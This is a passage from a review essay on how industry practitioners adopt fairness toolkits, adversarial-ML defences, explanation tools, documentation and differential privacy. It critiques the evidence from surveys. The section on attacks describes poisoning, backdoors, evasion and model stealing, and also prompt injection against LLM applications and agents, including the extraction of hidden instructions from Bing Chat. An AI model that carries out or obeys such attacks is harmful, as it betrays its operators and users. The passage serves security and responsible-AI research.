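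How people used the measures also differed by how they had learned about them. Half of those who had learned mainly through code looked at all the measures without thinking about their meaning, while none of the 10 who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines did so. These groups are too small to support a precise estimate. The discussions may have made people more careful, but careful people may also be more likely to seek them out.

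Three participants with long experience in machine learning but none in fairness compared results across groups without knowing the term "equalised odds". A survey only about toolkits would miss them.

Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits made people think more, or less, about harms that fairness measures don't cover, such as offensive categories in the data or a system that nobody should build. Participants disagreed about the effect of toolkits. One thought that using a toolkit blindly would narrow people's view of fairness to the code. Another thought that the large number of options taught people that there is no simple recipe. Both effects seem plausible, and the counts above suggest that the first is more common among beginners.

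One participant said that a company could hardly admit in public to changing some of its model's decisions after the fact to reduce bias, because people would see this as adding bias to the process. This method, called post-processing, is technically the easiest kind of adjustment for a team that can't retrain its model, but it may be the hardest to defend to customers.

### Reasons for adopting a toolkit

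The practitioners in these studies complained about toolkits that were hard to learn, but *From Expectation to Habit* found that ease of use didn't predict who adopts them. The paper reports a September 2024 survey of 181 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents rated statements about fairness toolkits on a seven-point scale and said how often they used them. The questions came from a standard model of technology adoption, in which beliefs and circumstances influence people's intention to use a technology, and that intention influences use.

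Each link in the model has an estimated coefficient. A coefficient of 0.5 means that when a factor is one standard deviation higher and the other factors stay the same, the model predicts an outcome half a standard deviation higher. Expecting the toolkit to be useful had the strongest link with intention to use it (0.47), followed by habit (0.32). Habit had the strongest link with actual use, well ahead of intention (0.16). Ease of use, enjoyment, other people's opinions and organisational support had no statistically significant effect.

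The published coefficient for the link between habit and use, 0.54, appears to be a mistake. A coefficient divided by its standard deviation should equal the test statistic, and it does for the other significant links. For habit, the standard deviation is 0.075 and the test statistic is 6.01, which implies a coefficient of about 0.45. Habit would still have the strongest link with use at that value.

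A larger concern is that the two questions partly measure the same thing, since people who use a tool often will tend to agree that using it has become a habit. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether making toolkits part of a company's daily routine would lead people to keep using them.

The survey may have found no effect for ease of use because the researchers gave priority to recruiting people who already knew fairness toolkits well from their work. People who had tried a toolkit such as Fairlearn and given up because it was too confusing were less likely to be included. It isn't surprising that ease of use matters little to people who have already learned to use a toolkit. The survey therefore doesn't contradict Lee and Singh, who also asked what hinders people who haven't yet adopted one.

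The survey leaves open whether organisational support affects use. The coefficient was 0.091 with a standard deviation of 0.054, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.20. The true effect could therefore be zero, or larger than the effect of intention, which the paper treats as real. The paper interprets the result as evidence that practitioners adopt toolkits on their own initiative. That goes too far, especially since many practitioners in other studies say they lack support.

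The recruitment also means the survey can't show how many practitioners use toolkits. Its respondents included project managers and ordinary software developers, and only 14% were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists.

### Signs of growth

Besides the progress in fairness testing since 2023, Deng and colleagues report that companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and other interventions.

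Toolkit use has almost certainly grown since 2019, because there was so little to use then. Microsoft's white paper on Fairlearn dates from May 2020. Two years later, Balayn and colleagues found 20 people with practical experience of Fairlearn or AIF360. They recruited partly through the toolkits' own chat channels, though, so their sample doesn't show how common such users were.

The number of available tools is a poor measure of demand. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) lists 62 open-source fairness repositories, only 20 of which still had active maintainers. Some of the other 42 may have failed to attract users, and others may have served their purpose once a researcher published a paper about them.

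More direct evidence comes from the 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues, in which a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in the 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues. In the 2019 survey, only 21% said their team prioritised fairness a lot or a great deal, and 36% said not at all. But the two samples differed, which can change the results considerably.

The share of survey respondents who say their team makes fairness a priority can rise simply because more of the respondents are responsible-AI specialists. Suppose that 70% of specialists say this, compared with 10% of everyone else. If specialists make up 20% of respondents, the overall share is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%. If they make up half of the respondents to a later survey, the share is 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind and no team has changed its practice. Deng and colleagues report that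 responsible-AI work has become more professional, so there may well be more specialists for such surveys to reach. An increase in specialists would be a real change in the industry, but it wouldn't mean that ordinary teams care more about fairness.

The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as who is recruited. Holstein and colleagues asked how much the respondent's team prioritised fairness. A data scientist may consider fairness very important and still answer "not at all", because the team never has time for it. A survey that asks for people's own opinions will therefore tend to get more favourable answers than one that asks about their team. The meaning of "fairness testing" can also change over time. In 2019 it usually meant comparing error rates between groups, while today a respondent might think of prompts that check whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes.

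Practitioners who call responsible AI important don't always practise it, as Nahar and colleagues found when they asked such people about their past projects. The Oldfield comparison is decent evidence that more practitioners now recognise fairness as an issue. It is weaker evidence that more of them have tried a toolkit, and weaker still that they test for bias every time they retrain a model.

A better test would ask every respondent the 2019 questions about fairness metrics and automated tests, and would recruit respondents in a similar way. Even then, the 2019 figures would be an unreliable baseline. If 16 of 69 people had metrics in 2019, the 95% Wilson interval is about 15% to 34%, and that doesn't account for who chose to answer. So a new survey that found 30% would not be clear evidence of growth.

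## Defences against attacks on machine-learning systems

Adversarial machine learning deals with deliberate attacks, whereas fairness testing looks for unintended errors. Researchers have published several thousand papers on adversarial machine learning. Since 2020, a few research teams have also asked companies what they do about such attacks, and most of the companies were doing very little.

### Four attacks and a standard defence

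*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, and *poisoning* means corrupting the training data. A *backdoor* is a kind of poisoning that takes effect only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. In *model stealing*, an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses its answers to build a copy. *Membership inference* means using a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.

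The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. Ordinary training minimises the model's average error on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises its average error on the worst altered version of each example:

min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, L measures the error, and E is the average over the training data. The alteration δ can be any change up to size ε. The inner step finds the alteration that increases the error most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

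Developers usually approximate the inner search by improving the alteration in small steps, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With 10 of these steps for every update to the model, training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a spam filter counts the suspicious features in each message and blocks any message with five or more. It makes no mistakes on a test set of 100 harmless messages, which have at most four such features, and 100 spam messages, which have at least five. If spammers learn to disguise up to two features per message, spam with only five or six features, say 30 of the messages, can get through. Lowering the threshold to three catches these messages again, but it also blocks the harmless messages that have three or four features,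 say 10 of them.

If one spam filter is 100% accurate without an attack and 85% accurate with one, and another is 95% accurate either way, the second ranks higher under the min-max objective, which depends only on worst-case accuracy. A company that used the second filter and never faced an attack would lose five percentage points of accuracy with no benefit.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) explains that many defences tested only against known attacks later failed against attackers who adapted to them. Researchers then developed "certified" defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee but often reduce accuracy and may need a larger model.

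### The first counts

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Microsoft, was the first study of how companies handle these attacks. It covered 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person.

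Their best-known finding is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. That figure is from the paper's introduction, but the results section gives 22 out of 25, leaving out three government organisations that didn't answer satisfactorily. The introduction's figure seems to include those three as lacking tools. The percentages are almost the same (89% and 88%), but 22 out of 25 is probably the right figure to cite.

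Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said it "looks futuristic" compared with everyday threats such as phishing. Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure against such attacks. Since 22 of the 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as banking, health care and cybersecurity, companies in general were probably even less prepared.

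When the researchers asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, poisoning got 10 votes, model stealing six and evasion two. (The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Academic research had concentrated on evasion, which is the problem adversarial training addresses, but even organisations that took attacks seriously were mostly worried about other kinds.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed individual practitioners online between July and October 2020. They report that 1,471 people opened the questionnaire and 94 completed it, of whom 83 remained after the researchers removed the students. Later papers give different numbers of participants, and Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, describe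 the study as interviews with 72 people.

Of the 83 respondents, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks on the questionnaire. Boenisch and colleagues also scored each respondent's awareness on a scale from 0, for the least aware people in the survey, to 1, for the most aware. The median was 0.39, which doesn't show that awareness was low, because the scale only compares respondents with each other.

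Up to half of the respondents had implemented general defences such as access control. Few had implemented adversarial training, though more knew what it was. These figures may be too high for practitioners in general, because the invitation named the survey's topic and respondents weren't paid, so people interested in security had more reason to finish it.

Most respondents (65%) called securing their models important or very important, but they scored hardly any higher on awareness than the rest (a correlation of 0.07). Practitioners' attitudes to fairness were similarly weak predictors of what they did about it.

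### How practitioners imagine an attacker

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. They first asked each person to draw how data moved through one of their projects and mark where an attack could happen, then described specific attacks. They date the interviews to April to July 2019 but also say that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to interview remotely, so the year is probably wrong. Two multinational companies had refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

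Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One reasoned that an evasion attacker would have to know which keys the company used. That might be true of someone breaking into a server, but an evasion attacker may need only to send the model an input, which many products let any customer do.

Seven of the 15 participants doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability to attack their models. Four thought the problem was for someone else to handle, such as the client or another team. One participant, whose product let users upload images, had seen few attempts to get around the rules and concluded that poisoning wasn't really a concern.

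Participants also had a wider view than most researchers, who tend to study a single model. Most described a chain of steps, and six said they had several pipelines or several uses of machine learning within one. An attack that works on one model in a laboratory may fail in such a system because a later step catches the error, but the chain also gives an attacker more places to start.

Thirteen participants mentioned a defence, and all 13 named a general one, such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that protects the model itself, but several of them used it for other reasons, such as having people check the data to improve its quality. A survey that asked about "defences" could therefore miss these measures.

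#### Root causes

Mink and colleagues wanted to know why defences were so rare. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid each $89 for an interview. The job advertisement didn't mention security, so this sample is less likely than the others to consist of enthusiasts, although Upwork freelancers may differ from other practitioners.

Nearly half of the participants didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. Participants mostly learned what a project, a degree or their employer's compliance training required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across the subject at university, but none could describe a specific defence.

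Most participants also couldn't tell whether their own systems were at risk. Only one had tested a model against deliberate attacks before release, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. One participant, whose company offered its models through a public interface, wrongly thought an evasion attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. Researchers have shown that attackers can build inputs that fool a model without any inside knowledge.

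Even participants who liked the idea of defences saw obstacles. Some had no time. Others said that clients wouldn't accept lower accuracy, especially in finance, where it means losing money. Many said they would look for a ready-made tool, but none knew of one. Three years earlier, Siva Kumar and colleagues had named three open-source libraries for testing models against attacks, so part of the problem was that practitioners hadn't heard of existing tools.

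Only one participant recalled a project that explicitly required thinking about attacks on machine-learning systems. That participant worked in defence intelligence and said of the attacks, "we see it all the time". This suggests that practitioners pay attention to attacks when they face them regularly. It would be useful to know how often other companies face them.

### Reported incidents

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Of the other 19, nine left the description blank or were too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security incidents, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

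Even some of those five cases are doubtful. Two involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents weren't sure anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One respondent described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked, and another said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the clearest case, employees who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

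None of the five descriptions includes the small, calculated alterations that adversarial training guards against. Adversarial training would not have reduced the damage done by the employees who sabotaged the labels, for example. A company could therefore face a real risk of attack and still be right not to use this defence.

The survey probably missed some incidents. When Grosse and colleagues later asked about a particular type of attack, one respondent mentioned users who tested which comments would trigger the company's spam filters, then shared what they learned. However, the researchers recruited partly through an online community for a library of attacks and defences, so respondents may have been more likely than most practitioners to recognise an attack.

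Half the respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17% thought it likely. To check that people weren't just worried about everything, the researchers included an invented attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Some respondents found even this attack highly relevant, but as a group they rated it significantly lower than the real ones.

Respondents who considered an attack irrelevant often said outsiders could not carry it out. Fourteen said this about poisoning, because outsiders had no access to the training data, and 11 gave a similar reason for evasion. Others said an attacker would have nothing to gain. Claims about motive are hard to check, but researchers can ask companies what access they give to outsiders.

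### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the threat models in academic papers with the access that practitioners said third parties had to their systems. A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. The study surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023.

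| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems gave third parties this access |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The model itself and the ability to send inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without that knowledge | The ability to send inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
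| Backdoor through direct access | The training data and the ability to send inputs | 4.7% |

Respondents who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data were mostly right about direct access, since 72% of the sample gave outsiders no direct access and only 7% made the data public. But an attacker could also tamper with data before a company collects it, and at least 42% of those who kept their training data closed took some of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48% also built on models from other organisations, which could already contain a backdoor.

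Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, for example, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. More respondents than that took over 30% of their data from public sources, but one attacker would rarely control all the public sources a company uses, so the criticism seems fair for poisoning.

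It is weaker for attacks that work by sending inputs. Most of the evasion papers in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most allowed far fewer, none, or an unlimited number. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000, so the situation these papers describe is fairly common.

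### Are practitioners right to ignore the threat?

Practitioners may be underestimating a real threat. If so, any company that starts monitoring its models should find attacks it had been missing, even if it thought it was safe. Or practitioners may be right to ignore attacks that assume access no real attacker has. In that case, even companies that monitor carefully should find few attacks, and those should involve simple tricks rather than methods from research papers.

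The incidents fit the second view better. Few respondents reported any, and the clearest ones involved no sophisticated technique. One start-up employee interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had seen many cases of criminals exploiting gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, but thought the criminals probably didn't know that adversarial machine learning existed.

Low counts, however, are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few practitioners were looking for them. The share who report an attack is roughly the share who have suffered one multiplied by the chance that they noticed. When 3.6% report an attack, the true share is 4% if 90% of victims would notice, but 18% if only 20% would. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how detectable attacks were, but the answers centred on 50 and varied too widely for the researchers to use.

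Some well-known attacks also come from outside the surveys. Mink and colleagues list attackers who poisoned the malware detection service VirusTotal so that it flagged harmless files, and others who fooled the face recognition of the Chinese payment company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Researchers have also repeatedly and successfully attacked commercial systems, which shows that such attacks are possible but not how often criminals attempt them.

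The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues offers some support for the idea that companies respond sensibly to risk. Respondents who had already experienced a circumvention or expected an attack had more safeguards in place, such as plans for responding to incidents. But better safeguards could partly explain why companies report circumventions, since a company that has them is more likely to notice when someone gets around them.

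Grosse and colleagues also point out that a defence makes sense only if it costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent. Suppose adversarial training would make a bank's model slightly less accurate, costing the bank $200,000 a year, and a successful attack would cost $2 million. The defence pays for itself only if it reduces the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than 10 percentage points. The bank can measure the cost of the lost accuracy quite easily, but it would struggle to estimate the reduction in risk without testing its models against attacks or monitoring them.

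The main reason to doubt that practitioners have good reasons for ignoring attacks is that nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed didn't know about the subject. They can't have weighed the risk and found it too small. Many companies may be right not to use adversarial training, but mostly by luck. They have a much weaker case for not monitoring their models, because monitoring doesn't reduce accuracy and would show them whether they have a problem.

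### Language-model applications and agents

Most of this evidence concerns models that output a label or a number. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues didn't send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. The study by Kakkad and colleagues appeared in February 2026, but its industry survey had only 12 respondents, some of whom the researchers recruited at a 2023 conference. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. About two-thirds expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance, which fits what Mink's interviewees said. (The paper gives 68%, which isn't a possible share of 12 people.)

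Companies that build on language models face a different problem, *prompt injection*, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the attack works because models can't reliably tell their operator's instructions from a user's text. In 2023, people used it to extract the hidden instructions of Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the top vulnerability in applications built on language models. The paper also reports that Swept AI, which does red teaming for clients, found severe prompt-injection vulnerabilities in vendors' deployed products. Swept AI has a commercial interest in finding such vulnerabilities, but the Bing Chat and My AI cases confirm that they exist.

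Prompt injection weakens the argument that real attackers lack access, because anyone can send text to a public chatbot. If the model is part of an agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or reading email, the attacker may not need to use the product at all. They can put the instruction in a message or web page that the agent reads.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers about whether they were aware of the risks in their own agentic products, motivated to address them and able to do so. The participants were recruited because they already had experience of addressing such risks, and IBM has an internal AI ethics board, so the study better shows what hinders developers who try to address risks than how many developers try.

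*From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026) reports a survey of 201 developers who use coding agents. These agents ask permission before certain actions, and the developer can read the request closely or simply approve it. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68%), having excessive permissions (64%) or running unsafe commands (62%). Of those surveyed, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents.

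Developers who knew of incidents were no more careful about approving actions, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. More concerned developers were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but the researchers found no link in 80 comparisons between a concern and a safeguard. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did.

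Many of these developers approve actions without checking them closely, even though they neither underestimate the threat nor consider it unrealistic. Neither explanation of why companies left older models undefended therefore accounts for their behaviour. The survey relies on self-reports, and few people would exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true rate of such approvals may well be higher.

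## Explanation tools, documentation and privacy methods

Practitioners seem to use explanation tools, mainly to debug their own models, more readily than they use defences against attacks. Documentation was patchy until about 2022 and has since become routine in some companies. Differential privacy seems to have spread much less, even though practitioners consistently rank privacy as their top responsible-AI concern.

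### What SHAP and LIME calculate

SHAP and LIME score input features for one prediction at a time. SHAP bases its scores on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and postcode to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. It gives the average applicant a 50% chance and Maria a 90% chance. Given only Maria's income, it would predict 70%, and given only her postcode, 60%. Income adds 20 points if it comes first (50 to 70) and 30 points if it comes second (60 to 90), so SHAP gives it the average, 25. Postcode adds 10 or 20 points, so it gets 15. The two scores add up to 40 points, the difference between Maria's prediction and the average applicant's.

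With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is its average contribution over every order in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Maria's application, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the scores. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can give different scores for the same applicant.

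Both tools explain the model's predictions, not real-world outcomes, so a score of 15 for postcode doesn't mean that moving house would make anyone more likely to repay. The scores can also understate how much a factor matters. If the data contain income twice, once in dollars and once in bands, the tools may split its importance between the two versions and make each look unimportant.

### Explanations for engineers

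For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and most of them hoped such tools would help with debugging. The other 30 or so described what their organisations had deployed. Feature scores were the most common type of explanation, and Shapley values the most common type of score.

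The paper lists eight examples of deployed explanations. Five were for engineers, and one each was for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None of the explanations went to the person whose loan or review was at stake. The list can't show how common these practices are, because it is only a selection and most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. But if such organisations rarely explained decisions to the people affected, others probably didn't do so more often.

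Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), choosing people with experience in interpretability or in communicating model results. Many had experimented with LIME or SHAP, but they were generally uneasy about relying on them. A data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with each run. The same person got consistent results from SHAP but didn't consider that good enough, since SHAP also only makes an estimate.

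These interviewees had several other ways to understand a model. They built test cases with colleagues who knew the subject, compared new models with old ones, and ranked features by importance. One consultant found that the top features were usually obvious, but that a client might learn something new from the fifth or sixth.

Use has probably grown since then. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in studies since 2023 increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to their audience, but that people still misread the results.

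### Trusting the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools. Watching people gives better evidence of how well they use the tools than asking them would. The researchers gave participants a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, along with either SHAP or InterpretML, a tool for building models that are easier to read. They had set up six problems for participants to find.

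| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on 1994 data, considered for use today | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

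The last two problems were easier, because participants could answer those questions without reading much from a chart. The other four problems were faults in the data. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice these faults, and they noticed something in 11 cases (25%). That figure is generous, because the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

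The team then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they had about as much confidence in the explanations and considered the model about as ready to deploy. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

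People might be more careful when they're using their own data and a real product is at stake. Still, participants had a tutorial and direct questions about the suspicious features, which they wouldn't usually have at work.

As practitioners gain experience, they may go from trusting explanation tools too much to trusting them too little. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 11 novices and 12 experts as they explored a dataset with SHAP. Novices tended to treat its scores as the truth. Experts often ignored the scores and wrote their own code, and several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Novices did slightly better on questions about the data and model (81% correct, against 74% for experts), perhaps because they had studied the charts more closely.

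That study provides only weak evidence about industry. All 23 participants were aged 21 to 30, and the researchers recruited some of them through university newsletters. The researchers had discarded a first round of recruits from public forums, most of whom knew less than their test scores suggested and used generative AI during the sessions.

### Explanations for the people affected

A misleading explanation matters more for a rejected loan applicant than for an engineer, because the applicant can't test it. An engineer can, for example, change the feature in the explanation and run the model again.

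Applicants also need to know what would change the decision. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that staff have to justify a refusal to the customer and also want to know how to turn it into an approval. A SHAP score of minus 15 for income doesn't show how much more income would be enough. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as another $4,000 a year. Some changes, such as becoming five years younger, are impossible, and Bhatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to find ones that are possible in real life.

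Their interviewees had other reasons for keeping explanations inside the company. The scores often differed from the judgement of subject experts, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in the data. Some explanations took too long to calculate while a customer waited, and some risked revealing private information.

These problems persisted several years later. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Data scientists might use SHAP and LIME for technical and legal audiences, but they had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 found it hard to explain models to people without technical training, and seven complained that there was no standard approach. The paper describes SHAP and LIME as frequently used but links only about five of the 14 to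 either tool.

Language models are harder to explain. A loan model might have 20 features, but a long document has thousands of words, and a score for each word explains little. In interviews about language-processing systems, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) found low satisfaction with current explanation methods (*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*).

### Model cards and datasheets

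A model card typically lists the model's purpose, developer and version, the uses it isn't suited to, the data used to test it, and the test results, ideally broken down by group of people. A card for the bank's model might give its error rates for men and women and warn that nobody has tested it on business loans. A datasheet answers a longer set of questions about a dataset, such as why it was created, what each row represents, what is missing, and who maintains it.

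Some companies do similar work under other names. Hong and colleagues found that developers and auditors, especially in heavily regulated industries, wrote a "model white paper" together before building anything. It explained each feature and why using it wouldn't break the law.

Elsewhere, documentation was often poor. According to Deng and colleagues, Heger and colleagues found in 2022 that practitioners documented data piecemeal and narrowly, with little connection to goals such as fairness. In an earlier field study by Passi and Jackson, teams had not properly recorded how they built features and chose metrics, so colleagues struggled to interpret the results and explain the model's outputs.

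*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, who named documentation among their biggest challenges. Documentation of public datasets, for example, was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) also concludes that documentation quality is inadequate, but it appears to cite the same interviews, so it adds little evidence that the problem lasted.

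The person who writes documentation rarely benefits from it, and it goes out of date. *Symphony* (2022) notes that datasheets and model cards are not linked to the underlying data and models, so someone has to update them by hand.

Model cards are nevertheless the default form of documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Google and Salesforce use them for their public models. The default makes it likely that a model has a card, but someone still has to fill it in properly.

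Deng and colleagues also report that company practices have changed since 2023, with designated staff now often doing the documentation and some teams keeping databases of failures reported by users. For some practitioners, documenting model evaluations well has become a performance target. They attribute this last finding to "several" studies but cite only two, so it is better evidence that such targets exist than that they are common.

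Practitioners worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise. Nahar and colleagues saw this happen when a team filled in its templates after the fact to satisfy clients. Performance targets could make the problem worse, because managers can count finished documents more easily than they can judge whether anyone learned from writing them. But documentation can be useful. A 2021 study by Karen Boyd, included in Deng and colleagues' review, found that datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems in training data.

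### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a calculation, such as a published statistic or the training of a model. Let M be a calculation that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

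The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much anyone can learn about whether a particular person is in the data. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that your record is in a hospital's dataset, and then sees a statistic computed from that dataset. If ε is 0.1, the insurer can be at most about 52% sure. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%, and if ε is 5, it is over 99%, which is hardly any protection.

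Stronger protection requires more noise. A common way to publish a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 patients when ε is 0.1. That barely affects a count of 5,000 people with diabetes, but it makes a count of 12 people with a rare disease useless. Each additional statistic also weakens the protection. Ten statistics with an ε of 0.1 each provide the same total guarantee as one with an ε of 1.

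Most of the evidence on why practitioners don't apply privacy methods is about a lack of knowledge. Deng and colleagues report that Sarathy and colleagues (2023) found practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy and federated learning, so they couldn't choose suitable methods. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that few people know both privacy and AI. The paper's title quotes someone who didn't know whether the team was doing well or badly.

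These findings don't show that training would lead teams to use differential privacy. Training wouldn't settle which ε to choose or make small counts accurate, and small groups are often the ones a fairness test most needs to measure. Differential privacy also interferes with ordinary work, as the title of Sarathy and colleagues' paper, *Don't look at the data!*, suggests. Data scientists usually begin by checking individual records for errors, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover because it applies only to the output of the noisy calculation. A well-trained team might reasonably decide that access controls are enough.

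It is also unclear how many companies use differential privacy. Deng and colleagues describe growing use of fairness toolkits, explanation tools and model cards, and report no similar growth for privacy methods. But they discuss only a few studies of privacy methods, so they could have missed such growth.

### Why some methods spread

The best-supported reason that practitioners use explanation tools more than documentation or privacy methods is that explanation tools help the developers themselves. An engineer who runs SHAP on a faulty model may find the problem within hours, whereas a model card mostly helps later readers and differential privacy protects people the developer will never meet. This fits Bhatt and colleagues' finding that engineers were the main audience for explanations, and the example in Nahar and colleagues' study of a data scientist who completed only the section of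 a template that helped with the task at hand. However, SHAP is also free and takes only a few lines of code, and none of these studies separated the effect of usefulness from that of convenience.

Legal requirements have had more mixed effects. Four of the 14 practitioners interviewed by Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues said the law required explanations in their current work, and regulation can help a team win support inside its company. The EU's GDPR also made privacy a priority for practitioners. But privacy laws such as GDPR don't require differential privacy, and a company can often comply in ways that are easier to carry out and to show to an auditor. Laws may therefore encourage documentation more than technical methods, though no study here tests this directly.

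The evidence that the burden of using a method limits its adoption is even weaker. Differential privacy makes results less accurate, which probably discourages companies from using it, but documentation has spread even though it takes a lot of work. None of these studies measured the burden a method placed on different teams and compared that with how many adopted it.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the difference either. Few of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues could accurately describe what the charts showed, but most relied on them anyway. A user can get a plausible chart from SHAP without understanding it, but to use differential privacy they must choose a value of ε and accept a less accurate answer. SHAP may therefore be popular partly because people can use it without understanding it, which is also why they misread it.

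## Red teaming and safety evaluation of generative models

Fairness toolkits and adversarial training both rely on knowing the right output, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or whether a photo shows a stop sign. But a chatbot asked to help with a cover letter could give thousands of good or bad replies, and nobody has a list of them.

### Why methods for classifiers transfer badly

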